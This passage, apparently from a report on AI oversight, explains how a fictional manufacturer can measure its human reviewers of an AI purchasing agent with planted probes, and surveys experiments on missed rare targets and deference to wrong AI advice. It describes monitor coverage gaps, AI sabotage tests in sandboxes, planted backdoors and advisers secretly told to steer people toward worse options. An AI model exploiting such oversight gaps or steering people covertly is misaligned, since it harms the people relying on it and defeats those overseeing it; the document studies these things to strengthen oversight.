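Wrong payments surely vary in difficulty too, but the right value of s for people reading purchase files could be quite different. The manufacturer could estimate it by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision, as Sterchi and colleagues did in their second experiment. Until it does, it should treat d′ as a rough aid and always report the detection rate and false alarm rate with it.

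### When the probes are easier than the real problems

All these calculations assume that real problems are as easy to detect as the probes. If that assumption is false, adding more probes won't correct the error. With 5,000 easy probes, the manufacturer would have a very precise estimate of how often reviewers catch easy problems, which would overstate how often they catch real problems that are harder to detect.

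Suppose 30 of the 50 harmful probes were easy and 20 were hard, spread evenly over the five types of fault.

| Type of fault | Easy probes caught | Hard probes caught | All caught | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong supplier | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| Duplicate payment | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Wrong quantity | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
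| Payment before delivery | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Outside the agent's authority | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Total | 29 of 30 | 12 of 20 | 41 of 50 | 69% to 90% |

The reviewers caught 97% of the easy probes and 60% of the hard ones. If four out of five real faults are hard, they catch about 67% of real faults, not 82%. The manufacturer doesn't know the true mix, because the faults it has never found are probably the hard ones. It can report the two rates separately and say that, for faults like the probes, the real figure lies between them.

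The rows for single types are too uncertain to rank, because with ten small cells, one or two will look bad by chance. But the reviewers caught only one of four hard wrong-supplier probes, which is a good reason to use more of them next quarter. The team must also label probes easy or hard before the reviewers see them, perhaps by trying them on former reviewers. If it labels a probe hard because people missed it, the breakdown by difficulty can't explain why they missed it.

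Software researchers have tested whether planted errors resemble natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports on 17 Pascal programs written independently to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions of these programs, each with one planted error, and measured difficulty by how long a program ran before it failed. Planted and natural errors both ranged from easy to very hard, which supports treating them as roughly equal overall. But errors of the same type were not equally hard, and occasionally a planted error corrected a natural one.

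Andrews, a computer scientist at the University of Western Ontario, found instead that errors planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while errors made by automatic rules were similar to real ones. Both studies concern the detection of errors by running programs, so they are little help in predicting what a tired accountant would notice. They do show that planted faults can be either easier or harder to detect than real ones, so a company can't assume its detection rate is too high or too low. The manufacturer's best check is still the comparison with replayed faults.

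### Estimating how many real problems got through

If the assumption holds, the probes give an estimate of how many real faults the reviewers missed. This is Mills's error-seeding method from software:

estimated real faults = real faults found ÷ detection rate on planted faults

Suppose the reviewers found 20 real faults in the same quarter. Dividing 20 by the detection rate of 0.82 gives about 24 real faults in total, so the reviewers missed about four. The detection rate's interval of 69% to 90% gives a range of 22 to 29 real faults. That range is too narrow, because chance also affects how many of the real faults the reviewers found.

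*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* shows how unstable the estimate can be. In a program with 80 real errors and 20 planted ones, a programmer finds 25 errors. If five of the 25 are planted, the method correctly estimates 80 real errors. It estimates 63 if six are planted and 105 if four are.

More planted errors would reduce that instability, but they wouldn't help if the real faults were harder to find than the planted ones. At the 67% detection rate from the example above, 20 faults found would mean 30 in all, with ten missed. If the queue actually contained four faults a week, or 52 in the quarter, the reviewers would have caught 38% and missed 32, but the method would still put the misses at ten. The method is weakest for subtle faults, where the manufacturer most needs it, because a fault that nobody finds changes neither the detection rate for planted errors nor the count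 of real faults found.

The 1977 report also describes a version without planted errors, in which two people search independently and compare their lists. If one reviewer finds 20 faults, the other finds 25 and 16 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 ÷ 16, or about 31. This avoids artificial cases, but both people have to read the whole queue. The estimate is too low if they miss the same subtle faults, because their lists then overlap too much, and too high if they search in very different ways.

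### The reviewers and the whole chain

When the monitor doesn't read everything the agent does, the calculation for the whole chain needs a third rate. Suppose the manufacturer's monitor reads 95% of the agent's activity, flags 80% of the wrong payments in what it reads, and sends every flag to a person. If reviewers catch 82% of those, the company as a whole catches

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.82 = 62%

of the wrong payments.

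| Where the probe enters | What the result measures | Expected detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewers' queue | The reviewers | 82% |
| Activity that the monitor reads | The monitor and the reviewers | 66% |
| Any agent activity, monitored or not | Coverage, monitor and reviewers together | 62% |

Pistillo and colleagues propose the last of these as a measure for AI companies, with planted flaws, such as a hidden backdoor, spread across all agent activity. They express it as a miss rate, which would be 38% here, and want it to show how well the human reviewers in particular perform. To show that, a company has to record where each probe stopped. If the team placed 50 probes at random in the manufacturer's agent activity, only about 38 would reach a reviewer, so it would need to place about 66 to test the reviewers on 50.

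The separate rates also show how much an improvement to each part could help. Perfect reviewers would raise the total from 62% to only 76%, because the other 24% of wrong payments never reach them. A perfect monitor would raise it to 78%.

Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if the team measures each one on the cases passed on by the previous step. Suppose half of the wrong payments are obvious and half are subtle. The monitor flags all of the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones they see and 69% of the subtle ones. Multiplying the average rates, 80% and 82%, gives 66%, but the chain catches 68% because most of the cases that reach the reviewers are obvious. This is another reason to test reviewers only on cases that the monitor would flag.

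Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest a similar figure for AI research, the share of an AI system's sabotage attempts that a company's oversight detects, overall and for each type of task. They would tell an AI system to sabotage the work in a sandbox, a closed copy of the real environment. They classify the result as a measure of *oversight capacity*, what the company can catch, because a controlled experiment doesn't quite show how much oversight happens in practice.

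### Watching the rate over time

Reid and colleagues list several figures that can show when reviewers have too much to do: the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each case, the escalation and override rates, and the detection rate on planted errors. Managers can learn from a falling detection rate that human oversight is getting worse before a real failure shows it, but only if they can tell a decline from ordinary variation.

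Weekly figures are nearly useless for this. Reviewers with a true rate of 82% will catch two or fewer of four probes in about one week in seven. The manufacturer should plot quarterly totals on a *control chart*, a graph with limits that chance alone rarely crosses. With 50 probes and a normal rate of 82%, it might use two limits:

- At 35 catches or fewer (70%), the team looks for an explanation. Chance alone would cause this in about 3% of quarters.
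- At 32 catches or fewer (64%), the company acts at once. Chance alone would cause this in about 0.2% of quarters.

If the true detection rate fell to 67%, a single quarter's result would fall below the upper limit about 70% of the time and below the lower limit less than 40% of the time. Stricter limits would catch more real declines but also lead the team to investigate more false ones. An early investigation takes little effort, so the upper limit can be sensitive.

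A running score can reveal a lasting decline sooner because the team doesn't have to wait for the end of the quarter. To detect a fall from 82% to 67%, the team adds three points for every miss and subtracts one for every catch, never going below zero. These weights reflect how much more likely a miss is, and how much less likely a catch is, at 67% than at 82%. At 82% the score tends to fall back towards zero, while at 67% it rises by about a third of a point per probe on average. The team can use simulation to choose the score that triggers an alarm, so that it gets no more false alarms than it can investigate.

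When the rate drops, the team should first check the probes. A new batch may be harder, or an update may have removed a useful line from the monitor's summary. The team should then check the false alarms. If reviewers block fewer harmful probes and fewer harmless ones, they have probably become more reluctant to report, perhaps because the purchasing department complained about delays. If they block fewer harmful probes but more harmless ones, they are getting worse at telling the two apart, and the cause is more likely to be workload, fatigue or an unfamiliar type of fault.

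Meanwhile, real payments keep coming. Reid and colleagues recommend that when the load exceeds the reviewers' capacity, the system slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The manufacturer should also have someone re-read the riskiest payments that reviewers approved during the bad period. Retraining, a common reaction to poor scores, would do little for reviewers who have 90 seconds for a file that takes six minutes.

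A good detection rate can hide other problems. A reviewer who blocks a wrong payment after the bank has sent the money is still credited with a detection, so the company should measure delay as well. Pistillo and colleagues would add up the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the repair. Chan and colleagues suggest checking past AI-generated work to see how much of it proved defective under different levels of review. If the detection rate and the share of defective work both rise, the probes have probably become too easy or too familiar.

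### What happens when the rate becomes a target

The detection rate is most informative when nobody gains from raising it. If the manufacturer pays reviewers a bonus for catching probes, the quickest way to earn it is to block more payments, as Paul does. Reducing the bonus for false alarms removes that temptation, but reviewers still gain by learning to recognise the probes.

Managers have even more ways to raise the detection rate, because they can influence the test itself. If the reviewers catch 97% of easy probes and 60% of hard ones, changing the mix from 30 easy and 20 hard to 45 easy and 5 hard raises the overall rate from 82% to 93%. Removing four of the nine missed probes as "disputed" changes the result from 41 out of 50 to 41 out of 46, or 89%. Nobody has to lie to make either change. Chan and colleagues also expect that companies with strong detection rates might share them selectively,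 which matters for proposals to make such figures public.

The control team should report to someone whose pay and reputation don't depend on the result. The team should fix the mix of difficulties before each quarter and list every probe it withdraws, with the reason and whether the reviewer had caught it. The manufacturer can still reward reviewers for raising real concerns, including reasonable ones that turn out to be wrong. If a manager's budget goes up when the reviewers are overloaded, that manager has a reason to report a low detection rate.

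## Laboratory experiments on rare targets and inserted test cases

Harmful probes make problems more common in the queue, and people search differently when they expect to find something. Psychologists have studied this in people searching images on a screen, mostly students but also a few radiologists and airport screeners. None were reviewing AI systems, so the experiments show how probes can affect attention but not how large the effect would be at a company like the manufacturer.

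### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* that made the low-prevalence effect widely known. Volunteers looked for tools among the overlapping objects in simulated X-rays of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) gives the lower share as 2% and adds that false alarms fell. Psychologists already knew that people keeping watch miss rare signals, but those signals soon disappeared. In screening, an image stays visible until the screener moves on, as an agent's log does for a reviewer.

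Some of these misses are slips: people who keep answering "nothing there" get faster and may press the key too soon. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed that many such misses disappear if people can correct their last answer. Chen and Howe note that in harder searches, letting people correct an answer or asking them to confirm it did not solve the problem. An undo button might therefore help a reviewer who clicked "approve" too quickly, but not one who never saw the fault.

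Most of the effect comes from a shift in the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report them by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. Their sensitivity hardly changed. This figure of 1.8 is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data. Still, rarity clearly makes people more reluctant to report targets, like Mara, the manufacturer's most reluctant reviewer.

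Feedback makes the shift larger. When people are told after every answer whether they were right, they mostly hear "correct, no target" and come to expect no target. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion moved about one standard deviation further with such feedback than without it. They also describe experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which the effect disappeared without feedback.

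The tendency to miss rare targets can even reverse. When people sort ambiguous items without feedback and one category becomes rare, they start to count borderline items as part of that category. AI review may resemble this sorting as much as it resembles searching for a tool in a suitcase, because "harmful" has no sharp boundary and reviewers seldom learn that an approval was wrong. Reviewers who see few real problems might therefore report more trivial oddities, rather than miss serious problems more often.

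### Radiologists and airport screeners

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment very close to a hidden-probe programme, run in the breast-screening service of an American hospital. Over nine months, the researchers inserted 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. The cases carried invented names and reference numbers, and radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. None reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after the last case was inserted, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study.

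The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to people who were looking for them. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that chance could explain.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the gap, since the radiologists should have cared more about patients they believed were real. But interruptions and fatigue in a busy clinic could also cause misses. The clinic's miss rate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 19% to 44%, because it is based on only 50 cancers.

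According to Wolfe, similar effects occur in newly trained airport screeners and in laboratory specialists who read cervical cancer tests. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners examined five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected more of these weapons in the fourth set and still did better in the last set, when the weapons were rare again.

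### Bursts of frequent targets

Artificial signals usually helped the watchkeepers in Reece's review catch more, but possibly by making them readier to press the button rather than better at perceiving signals. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments from the 1960s by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which the frequency of signals affected only the criterion, which is how readily a person reports a signal.

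In 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including a second searcher and a forced delay before answering. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one succeeded, inserting bursts of bags with frequent targets. Chen and Howe describe how volunteers searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. At each of ten points, the experimenters inserted 40 extra bags, half of them with a target, and gave feedback on these. The bursts raised the overall share of bags with a target from 2% to about 16%.

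The volunteers then missed no more targets in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and their d′, the standard measure of sensitivity, stayed about the same. In later burst experiments with airport screeners and readers of cervical tests, however, d′ rose. It is still unclear whether bursts help people see better or mainly make them more willing to report a target.

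Chen and Howe report that another of the 2007 remedies partly worked. When volunteers searched for any kind of tool, including one tool in many of the images helped them find a different, rare one. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

### Probes scattered through the task

A burst takes people away from real work for a while. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead scattered single probes through the task. They ran four experiments with students and scored only the answers to the real images, so the results show how the probes affected performance on them.

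The first experiment compared the two methods. In it, 102 students looked for a T among lopsided Ls. Each student searched two sets of 250 real images, 10% of which contained a T, and got no feedback on them. One set also included 50 extra images, and after each one the screen showed whether there was a T and where. For 52 students, the extra images came in a burst in the middle of the set, and half of the images contained a T. For the other 50 students, the extra images were scattered at random through the set, and all of them contained a T.

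Both methods raised detection of the real Ts by about the same amount. The students also took slightly longer to decide that an image contained no T (2.99 seconds on average, compared with 2.76), which suggests that they searched more thoroughly. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

In the next experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of 150 real images. The Ts appeared among Ls and the Os among Qs, so the two targets had almost no features in common. Becker and colleagues then added 50 probes with feedback and varied how many of them contained each letter.

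| Share of probes showing the letter | Share of all images with the letter (10% without probes) | Gain in detection (Cohen's d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Cohen's d is the average gain divided by how much the gain varied between students. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Students improved most at finding a letter that every probe showed, and did not improve at finding a letter that no probe showed. The unprobed letter may not have benefited because the probes made it rarer. Adding fifty probes with a T left Os in only 7.5% of the images, according to the shares in the middle column, which are calculated from the design.

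Eye tracking helped to explain the gain. Becker and colleagues recorded where 32 students looked while searching 24 letters at a time, with four out of five probes showing the same target. Detection rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them. In images without a target, the students looked at about as many letters with probes as without (an average of 16.8 compared with 16.5), but in a different order. For roughly the first twelve glances, they favoured letters that resembled the frequently probed target.

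Students missed targets either because they never looked at them or because they looked without recognising them. With probes, the first kind of miss fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of the images with a target, while the second kind didn't change reliably. Detection of the rarely probed letter also improved in this experiment, though less clearly. A modest share of the probes may be enough to keep people looking for a type of target.

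Until the last experiment, feedback had always revealed which images were probes. In that experiment, 38 of the 81 students received no feedback, so they couldn't tell probes from real images. The condition without feedback is the closest match to a hidden test case in AI review. Four out of five probes again showed the same letter. Across all 81 students, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the gain was about as large without feedback as with it. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common.

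Feedback may still help with less common types. Students who got feedback became slightly better at finding the rarely probed letter, while those without it did not improve. However, the gain was only just significant on a one-sided test, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Feedback may help because a probe can't change people's expectations if they don't notice it, and the students without feedback missed about 30% of the probes.

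Becker and colleagues suspect that probes improve sensitivity because detection rose without more false alarms, but false alarms were too rare for this to be strong evidence. If the false alarm rate started at 1%, a greater willingness to report targets could raise detection from 68.0% to 75.6% while raising false alarms only to about 1.8%. The eye movements are stronger evidence because they show that students looked at targets they would otherwise have overlooked.

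It is unclear how much of this applies to AI review. The students usually needed a few seconds to decide whether an image contained a simple shape, but a reviewer at the manufacturer spends six minutes on a file. The nearest equivalent to the students' first glances may be the part of the file a reviewer checks first. A reviewer who has recently caught several wrong suppliers might go straight to the payee's name, but these experiments didn't test anything like that.

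### When a problem is hard to recognise

A T is easy to identify once someone looks at it. Chen and Howe also tested a harder task, in which pale discs with fuzzy edges stood for malignant tumours. For the same amount of labour, they compared having two people read every image with having one person read every image plus many extra ones containing fake targets. The fake targets raised prevalence from 4% to 44%, and the participants knew about them.

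The fake targets probably raised detection, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ was no better than with two readers. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. Only 13 people searched the images with fake targets, most participants were students, and the comparison was with double reading rather than with one reader and no fake targets. Even so, the result is a warning for AI review, where a wrong payment can look almost exactly like a right one. Frequent probes might lead reviewers to block both harmful and harmless actions more often, which the manufacturer would see in its results on harmless probes.

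### When probing inflates the detection rate

A company that measures its reviewers only during a period of frequent probing will overestimate how many real problems they catch after it stops. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, detection was 74.4% with probes and 68.7% without. The company avoids this error if it keeps probing at the same rate, because its reviewers keep catching real problems at the higher rate, as long as the probes cover the same types of fault.

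The probes in that experiment made up a quarter of all images. The manufacturer's probes make up 2% of the queue and raise the share of cases with a problem from 1% to 2%. It's hard to say whether such a small rise matters. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, the effect of a one-point rise would be negligible. But their comparisons covered differences of 25 to 48 points, and few studies have tested prevalence below 1%.

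By contrast, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a search game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to see. If rarity explains even part of the gap, a few probes could noticeably change how many real problems reviewers catch when those problems are extremely rare. Evans and colleagues raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to 1% by inserting cases, and considered this change too small to matter. If they were wrong, the radiologists may miss even more than 30% of cancers when no cases are inserted.

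The manufacturer couldn't settle this with its own data. It would need about 980 harmful probes at each rate of probing to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 68.7% and 74.4%. At four harmful probes a week, that would take almost five years for each rate.

If the manufacturer uses more wrong-supplier probes next quarter and reviewers respond as the students did, they will get better at noticing wrong suppliers but may pay no more attention to duplicate payments than before. The overall detection rate could rise even if detection of duplicate payments did not, so the team should keep some probes of every type in the queue and continue to report results for each type separately.

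It is not clear how similar two faults must be for probes of one to help reviewers notice the other. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might prompt people to look for weapons in general, but they haven't tested this. Reviewers might see wrong suppliers and duplicate payments as two forms of payment error, or as being as different as a gun and a water bottle. Either way, the team can't write probes for a type of failure that nobody has thought of, and practice with other probes may not help reviewers notice it.

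## Experiments that plant errors in AI output

The students in those experiments had to find a target themselves, whereas a reviewer usually has to decide whether to believe a conclusion an AI has already reached. Researchers study this by planting known errors in an AI's answers and counting how often people accept them. Most participants so far have been doctors using AI as an aid, which is a different job from working through a queue of escalations. They also knew they were in a study, even if they didn't know about the errors.

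### Doctors who see wrong AI readings

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a newly developed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

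Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used written cases instead of images. Twenty radiology residents, who are doctors training as specialists, each read 15 invented reports. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong and 77.3% when it was correct. They had some doubts about the wrong estimates, with a median confidence of 3 out of 5 compared with 4 for the correct ones, but they often followed them anyway.

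These gaps exaggerate the harm that wrong advice does. Correct advice raises accuracy, so the drop from correct to wrong advice includes the loss of useful help. Measuring the harm separately requires a condition without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) included one. When the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time on their own and 53% of the time with the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students.

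| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | Correct AI advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | Correct AI advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | Correct AI advice | 77.3% | 45.3% |
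| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | Correct AI advice | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* | Clinicians | No AI | 63% | 53% |

The last column is the closest thing here to a detection rate, and it ranges from 20% to 89%. No single figure from it would be a sensible forecast of the detection rate for reviewers of AI agents.

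Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested radiologists with mistakes an AI had really made, much as a company might test its reviewers by replaying old cases. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans from a practice that routinely uses the AI software. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one healthy spot as an aneurysm. Each radiologist read every scan twice, with and without the AI's marks, at least four weeks apart. They did not know the study's design or the mix of cases, and they first saw five examples in which the AI was right.

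The three least experienced readers were certain that the falsely marked spot was healthy in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 both times. The AI also helped the least experienced readers find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it. Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

In AI review, the same mistake would be blocking a harmless payment because the monitor flagged it. A summary that wrongly calls a harmful payment routine would usually do more damage. There is some evidence that this kind of false reassurance also misleads people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found unaided.

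Experience made the effect smaller in all three radiology experiments, but it is hard to say how much it protects people. Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced readers still got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong, and Kim and colleagues had only three readers in each group. In any case, few reviewers of AI agents have ten years of practice reviewing them.

People don't always trust an AI more than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that reading came from an AI rather than a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but some was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong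 advice lowered accuracy whatever the label. Part of what looks like automation bias may be the effect of seeing an answer before forming one's own.

### Planted mistakes in a chatbot's advice

A chatbot's explanation resembles an agent's log more than a mark on a scan does. *Trust or Verify?* (2025) registers a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in which every doctor works through the same six invented patients with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group receives six sound recommendations, while three of the six given to the other group contain deliberate errors. Graders who don't know which group a doctor is in then score the doctor's diagnoses and reasoning.

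NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an experiment with 44 doctors. Those given flawed ChatGPT recommendations scored significantly lower, even though all the participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of participants did, so the average includes doctors who never read the errors. The effect on those who did read them was probably larger.

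*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), tested a remedy on 72 doctors. Three of six recommendations again contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's score on a standard test and, for each patient, a traffic light showing three other AI models' ratings of the recommendation's accuracy. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The remedy depends on the other models detecting the chatbot's error, and if they miss it too, the light will be green for a wrong recommendation.

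Help from a second AI can also draw reviewers' attention to the wrong problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert programmers received AI-written code reviews. They found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. There seem to be no experiments that plant faults in AI-written code and count how many programmers catch, an unfortunate gap because agents' logs contain a lot of code.

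### When the model seems to know more

Many reviewers will have to judge work that they couldn't have done themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers a task of this kind. Over several weeks, each freelancer received up to 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, with two possible answers per question. They read GPT-4's answer and could research it online before stating how likely each option was. The errors were GPT-4's own mistakes rather than planted ones, and the freelancers knew that the model was right most of the time but not always.

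Doing research made the participants more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its claims, but this produced no overall improvement. People who already believe an answer probably look for support and find it, as the paper's title suggests. A company that asks its reviewers to spend longer on difficult cases could likewise make them more confident in wrong answers.

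Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both people and chatbots alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they had exchanged few or no messages with the model. This is consistent with people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy produces good scores while the model is mostly right, but it provides no check on the model where the person knows less. If a model is right 75% of the time, someone who accepts all its answers also scores 75% but detects none of its errors.

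### The Anthropic trial

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a trial in which the AI steered people without making mistakes. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme. They had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

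For each participant and each choice, the agent made the best honest case for one of two options, picked by coin flip. Participants chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The participants knew they were in a study and working with an AI agent. None of them suspected that the agent's preferences were assigned, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an account on a German AI news site. In 39% of the decisions, the participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they held a view that the agent disagreed with, they switched sides 60% of the time.

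The coin flip had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation to expand or end the programme. It moved the recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could be chance. But the four assigned preferences together predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues present that comparison as exploratory. They registered their plan only after 17 participants had started, and most participants knew the methods but not farming.

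The 86% is not a miss rate, because both options were reasonable and accepting a competent colleague's suggestion is often sensible. Experiments with a clearly worse option are more worrying. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. These instructions multiplied the odds of people preferring that option by roughly five to eight, and most people still called these advisers helpful.

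The coin flip is useful to companies because it measures deference without needing a right answer. The manufacturer leaves arguable payments out of its ordinary probes, but it could invent some and write two honest summaries of each, one leaning towards approval and one towards blocking. It would then choose at random which summary to show. If reviewers block 30% of the payments with the first kind of summary and 70% with the second, the wording is determining many of their decisions. About 21 decisions with each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

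### How the participants' knowledge affects the results

People who know they are in a study may take more care than they do at work, or less, since no patient will suffer. The radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, which suggests that extra care is more common. However, cancers were also far more common in the laboratory set, which may explain some of the difference.

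When reviewers know that some answers are wrong, their task changes from using advice to checking it, so the detection rate is closer to what people can do when they are looking for errors. A vague warning may have little effect, though. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment knew that the model was sometimes wrong and still grew more confident in its wrong answers.

The number of errors is the most revealing detail to disclose. A doctor who knows that three of six recommendations are wrong will keep searching after finding two and can stop after finding three. The Lahore trial's registration listed this number in a field marked "hidden", while the open part disclosed only that some recommendations would be flawed.

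People who aren't told how often the AI is wrong still get a sense of it as they work. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when a system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand. The AI was wrong in 30% of the main cases in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and in about half of those in the Lahore trial. Only 1% of the manufacturer's escalations contain a problem, so the low-prevalence effect suggests that its reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of equally difficult errors than the participants in those studies did.

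By contrast, two of the radiology experiments opened with a run of correct answers, which encourages trust and should lower detection. But the run was only five or ten cases long, far shorter than the runs of harmless cases that the manufacturer's reviewers see.

### Does practice with wrong answers help?

There is little direct evidence that practice with wrong answers makes people more careful, though we would expect it to if a run of correct answers makes them trusting. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than those who received no such instruction. Crews in the same experiment were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, which is a reason to doubt that a second reviewer solves the problem. In another simulation, making people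 responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias.

But hearing about errors is different from being fooled by one. Participants in the Lahore trial took a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output, and they still did worse with flawed recommendations. Since both groups took the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that gives medical students a lecture on AI's limitations and then lets them practise with a chatbot. It notes that there is little research on automation bias at that stage of training.

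No one knows how long any benefit would last. If planted errors work mainly by making errors seem common, as probes did for the students searching for letters, the effect should fade once reviewers return to a queue with almost no errors. A specific habit, such as comparing the payee with the name on the order, might last longer. Regular probes with feedback would make the duration matter less, because the training would never stop.

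The manufacturer could not find out whether training works by testing its own five reviewers. If training raised the detection rate from 70% to 85%, it would take more than a year to detect the difference between trained and untrained reviewers, and the effect might have worn off by then. With so few reviewers, the result would also depend heavily on who was in which group. A company with several hundred reviewers could train a randomly chosen half and compare the groups after one month and again after six.

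### Testing whether oversight meets the law

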